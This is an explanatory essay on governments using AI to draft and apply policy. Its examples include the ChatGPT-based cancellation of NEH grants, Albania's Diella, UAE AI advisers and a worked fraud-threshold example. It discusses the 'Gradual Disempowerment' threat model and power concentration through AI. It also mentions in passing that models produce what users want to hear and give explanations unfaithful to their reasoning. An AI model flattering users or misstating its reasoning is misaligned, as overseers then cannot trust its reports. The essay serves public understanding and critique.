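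Outsiders disagree about whether agencies have used SweetREX, one of the best-known AI policy tools. An associate of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built it to help the government cut regulations. A post on Notice & Comment describes its use at the federal housing department and the consumer finance bureau, where staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations. The campaign group Public Citizen says it is unclear whether DOGE used the tool, and that the housing department hasn't commented. If the post is right, the agencies made it easier for staff to agree with the tool than to disagree.

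Members of Congress also use AI to draft bills. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays a Politico report that error-filled drafts have overwhelmed the lawyers who prepare legislation for the House of Representatives. According to Babel's *Politico*, another account of the same report, one source said the lawyers spent longer correcting these drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves. The people who brought in the drafts often couldn't explain clearly what they wanted to achieve. This may be more worrying than the errors, because explaining a bill to a lawyer used to show sponsors whether they had a clear idea. There was no confirmed case of either chamber voting on a bill written entirely by AI.

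### Fourteen hundred cancelled grants

An American court has considered who is responsible when officials adopt a language model's judgments wholesale. In 2025 two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience", and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected black civil rights.

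In May 2026 the court found the cancellations unconstitutional. It rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT's answers merely provided context. The court said the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

This ruling is useful to anyone who wants a person to be held responsible for AI-assisted policy. It also shows that officials made the policy when they wrote the question ChatGPT applied to each grant. The question was only a few words long and did not define what it meant for a grant to relate to DEI. Outsiders could not object to the wording until the funding was gone.

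### Albania's minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented Diella, a chatbot depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as his minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where people get official documents. Rama promised that Diella would award all public tenders without corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, and the government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

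Diella's legal position was more modest than its title suggested. The president's decree appointing the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human politician answers for it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the state will not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella, and that the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

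It is also doubtful that Diella has done much procurement work. In the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister says she aims to bring AI into public tenders in the autumn of the following year. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, which will handle a range of procurement processes. He says anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

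If the government keeps this promise, a losing bidder could check the documents herself instead of relying on Diella. She would need to see the scoring criteria as well as the scores, since an official can still favour a friend's company by deciding how much experience or price should count. People still make that choice and build the system, even if they no longer score the bids. The investigative journalists at OCCRP reported that the agency which created Diella was itself under investigation over rigged tenders (relayed in 24 Orë's *OCCRP*).

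### The Emirates' AI advisers

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan, described in a government white paper, to build a "digital twin" of its legal system that would put all the country's legislation and case law on one machine-readable platform. Shafaqna's *UAE Explores AI-Assisted, Dynamic Lawmaking* reports that the platform would help find gaps in the law, draft new laws under human supervision and track their effects. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said at Davos in January 2026 that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. In November she still described the system as under development, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

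In September 2026 the UAE cabinet launched 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Khaleej Times reports in *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) that the cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of AI agents. How much this changes decision-making depends on whether a minister still has to consider each decision before it takes effect.

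People in the Emirates can read a law once the government publishes it, but they probably won't see the AI's recommendation, because the new system has to keep cabinet business confidential. The Federal National Council, which debates federal bills, can ask for amendments, but the country's rulers can override it. Because so few people are in a position to object, a minister's duty to read the recommendation critically matters more than it would in a country with a strong parliament.

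### Who chose the nine?

Suppose a benefits agency asks a language model to draft a rule on when its fraud system should flag a claim for investigation. The draft sets the threshold at a 10% probability of fraud. An official might well approve this number without questioning it, because it looks like a technical setting.

The 10% depends on a judgment about harm. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_false the cost of a false accusation and C_miss the cost of a missed fraud. If the system flags the claim, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it accuses an honest person. If it doesn't, there is a *p* chance that it misses a fraud. Flagging does less harm on average if

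**(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss**

which is the same as

**p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If missing a fraud is nine times as bad as accusing an honest person, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. Among ten claims that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, about nine are honest and one is fraudulent. Under the draft rule, accusing all nine honest people counts as no worse than missing the one fraudster.

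The choice of threshold can affect thousands of people. Suppose a system gives 2,000 claims a fraud probability above 50%, and 70% of them are fraudulent. It gives another 12,000 a probability between 10% and 50%, and 20% of these are fraudulent. With a threshold of 50%, the system flags 1,400 fraudsters and 600 honest people. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises those numbers to 3,800 fraudsters and 10,200 honest people.

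The 10% threshold treats a missed fraud as nine times as bad as a false accusation, but nobody had to make that judgment to arrive at the threshold. An engineer may have entered nine as a weight when training the fraud system. A manager may have picked 10% because it produced as many cases as her investigators could handle, or the supplier may have set it as the default. The language model may have written 10% because similar figures appear in other agencies' documents. In any of these cases, the nine-to-one ratio may not be recorded anywhere.

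An overseer can calculate the ratio from any threshold *t* as (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*. For 0.1 this gives 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. A threshold of 0.5 also reflects a value judgment, that both mistakes are equally bad. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal was ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, so the threshold would be 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

The right ratio depends on what happens after a flag. If an investigator only phones the employer, a false accusation does the claimant little harm, and a ratio of nine may be reasonable. If the agency stops her payments for two months, she may lose her home. If the agency starts with phone calls and later moves to stopping payments, keeping the ratio at nine becomes much harder to defend. The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that a false accusation harms everyone equally, but the harm is greater for someone with no savings.

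The agency should therefore publish the ratio in ordinary words in the explanation that accompanies the rule. A minister would think before signing a statement such as "We consider one missed fraud as bad as nine false accusations."

### Caputo's conditions, tried on the fraud rule

Caputo's 2025 paper is about letting AI systems help govern AI, for example by setting the risk level at which a developer must test a model more thoroughly. He thinks American administrative law offers lessons because legislatures have long delegated work to agencies that know more than the legislatures do and may have different aims. His conditions can also be applied to the fraud rule.

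He would delegate only for specific and limited purposes. "Draft a rule on when to flag a claim for investigation" meets this condition, but "reduce fraud" would let the model propose higher penalties or shorter appeals. Suppose the draft rule also stops payment as soon as the system flags a claim. The condition works here because an official can see that this goes beyond the task and remove it, but she has to read the whole draft.

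The model also needs a guiding principle. An instruction to "protect public money while avoiding hardship" is compatible with a threshold of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. American courts have accepted principles this vague for human agencies. With an AI system, it is possible to require a more precise instruction, because the agency can test it on old claims before anyone is affected. If the minister instead required that the system flag no more than one honest person for each fraudster, a threshold of 0.5 would pass, with 600 honest people and 1,400 fraudsters flagged, and a threshold of 0.1 would fail, with 10,200 honest people and 3,800 fraudsters flagged.

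Caputo suggests that some matters should stay with people, or at least under close human instruction, such as critical risk thresholds and the use of autonomous AI in the military. For the fraud rule, I would add the ratio and any power to stop someone's payments before a hearing. The model can calculate what happens at ratios of 1, 4 and 9, and an elected minister can choose between them. Having the minister sign the rule isn't enough if the minister sees only the final 10%.

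The requirement to give reasons is harder to meet. A model asked to explain its 10% threshold will produce a fluent paragraph, but the paragraph may have little to do with how it arrived at that number. The agency can decide on its own reasons, state them under its own name and keep the instructions it gave the model. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends showing these instructions to whoever reviews the draft, since language models tend to produce answers that users want to hear. The prompts "Justify a 10% threshold" and "What are the strongest objections to a 10% threshold?" will produce very different drafts.

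Public participation could change the number. A food bank might write that people whose payments stop usually fall behind on rent within three weeks, which is evidence about C_false that neither the agency nor the model had. This evidence helps only if somebody considers it, and an AI summary of 5,000 comments might reduce it to "some respondents mentioned hardship". Ascher doubts that agencies can easily check such summaries without reading the comments again. He suggests running the summary tool on old consultations and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking whether its summary includes a sample of comments that staff already consider important. He thinks an agency that can't practicably check the tool may have to do without it.

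The draft rule therefore passes the first test after one deletion and fails the others until somebody chooses the ratio openly. Caputo's conditions seem useful here because a reviewer can use them to find the part of the rule that matters, though not to determine what the ratio should be.

Caputo concedes that his analysis is preliminary and offers no final rules for when to delegate. He describes administrative law as an imperfect set of often vague rules that don't fit many of the problems of governing AI, and he notes that the Supreme Court is revising the law he draws on. These rules work on agencies partly because officials dislike losing in court. But a model has no reputation or career to protect, so the conditions on delegation have to bind the people who use it.

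### Taking a decision back

If the minister later decides that nine was wrong, she can change the threshold in a minute. It is much harder to stop using the system, and harder still to undo what it has done. A researcher who wins back a cancelled grant after a year may have lost her assistant and her access to an archive.

As a precaution, the agency's permission to use the fraud system could expire after two years unless the minister renews it. Renewal would require published figures on how many honest people the system flagged, since without them it would soon become a formality. The expiry date would make someone reconsider even a system that nobody had updated. Caputo proposes a duty to explain material model updates in his 2026 paper, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, but that duty wouldn't apply to such a system. The safeguards in the rule should not expire with the permission,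 because investigators would then have no limits.

The threat to let the permission expire isn't credible if the agency can't manage without the system. Suppose the agency uses AI to decide 400 claims a day, and a caseworker can decide eight, so doing the work by hand would take 50 caseworkers. If the agency has kept only ten, 320 claims will go undecided each day, or 6,400 after four working weeks, and the minister will probably turn the system back on. The agency can prepare for a shutdown without keeping 50 people idle. It could have the ten caseworkers decide 80 real claims a day without AI, train staff in other departments to join them, and make provisional payments to the most urgent claimants while the system is off.

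People who draft rules also need practice. Ascher worries that relying on language models for intellectual work could erode agency staff's analytic ability, and quotes Dooling: "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." At the Department of Transportation, the presenter expected staff to catch Gemini's mistakes. But ProPublica found from federal data that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. An agency could preserve some skill by having its staff write a few rules each year without AI, including one or two difficult ones.

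The contract also has to allow the agency to leave. It should let the agency take its records, instructions and test cases to another supplier, and require the old supplier to keep the service running during the move. The Notice & Comment post on SweetREX points out that American procurement law favours quick commercial purchases, which often don't include a thorough check of transparency. An agency that doesn't ask for these terms before signing will have little bargaining power afterwards, particularly if it has already let its caseworkers go.

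### Losing influence by small steps

All these precautions cost money every year and look wasteful until somebody needs them, so a manager who cuts one may be making a sensible decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues much more broadly that people could lose most of their influence over society through steps like this, even if no AI system tries to seize power and nobody makes an obviously bad decision.

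"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government depends on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reasons to keep them reasonably content besides the fear of losing an election. If AI systems can do more and more of this work, those reasons weaken. Competition puts any company or country that holds back from using AI at a disadvantage. Losses of influence in one area also lead to losses in others, because whoever gains wealth from AI can use it to influence laws and opinion. People might keep the right to vote while their votes have less and less effect.

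A benefits agency might begin by using a model to draft explanations. The next year it also uses the model to summarise comments, because there are too many to read. Charities and companies then use AI to write more comments, and longer ones. The agency doesn't replace the drafters who retire, and judges' clerks start to rely on AI summaries of the record. Every step saves time, and an auditor might approve each one. But after ten years, nobody can tell a minister why the fraud threshold is 10% without asking the model.

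Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that he doubted this would happen if developers learned to make each AI system reliably do what its designers intend, without much extra cost. People could then ask their own AI advisers whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. He was more concerned that a small group of people would use AI to take power. Another objection is that the argument is hard to test, because almost any convenient use of AI can be described as the first step.

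The cancellation of 1,400 humanities grants fits Greenblatt's worry rather well. It would once have required many officials to read the files, and some might have refused or told a journalist. Two people with ChatGPT could do it without them. But it is also an example of what Kulveit and his co-authors fear, because a government that no longer needs its officials' cooperation has lost one of its restraints, so the two dangers are probably less separate than the debate suggests.

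The prediction about society as a whole is much more speculative than the claim about agencies. Even if that prediction is wrong, an office can lose the ability to work without an AI system. An agency can watch for this by regularly asking staff to explain a rule and to decide some cases unaided. Aligned advisers would help the minister only if she had kept the power to act on their advice.

### Whether AI could make government easier to understand

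There is a good case that AI could instead make government clearer than it has ever been. Caputo argues that the conflict between having capable agencies and keeping them under control has changed little because human psychology hasn't changed. He thinks the conflict could change if people learn more about why AI systems act as they do than they can about why officials do.

Today's methods can't provide this, since a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced it. But some of the benefit doesn't require looking inside the model. The court in the humanities case could read the officials' question and ChatGPT's answer for each grant. Ascher calls such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive "extremely rare" in constitutional litigation. If the same two officials had read the grants themselves, they might have left only a list of cancellations.

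AI could also make the law easier to use. If the Emirates opened their digital twin to the public, a shopkeeper could ask which laws apply to her and get an answer with references she could check. Before a draft rule takes effect, an agency can test it on old claims and publish how many honest people it would flag. Few legislators could have found this out in the past.

The same technology makes it easy to produce more text than anyone can read. An employee who asked for a new 200-page draft every 20 minutes would have 120 drafts after a 40-hour week. Reading them at five minutes a page would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for most people. Zerzan told his colleagues that they were "flooding the zone". Ascher proposes instead that an agency generate no more than its staff have time to review properly.

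Whether government becomes clearer therefore depends heavily on what officials have to disclose. The exchanges with ChatGPT became public because the people who had lost their grants sued. A duty to publish the instructions and outputs behind each AI draft would at least show the public more than they usually see of a human drafter's work, though Public Citizen (2026) opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking. Officials who expected publication might word their questions more carefully, some to get a fairer answer and others to hide what they wanted, and readers of the published record couldn't always tell which.
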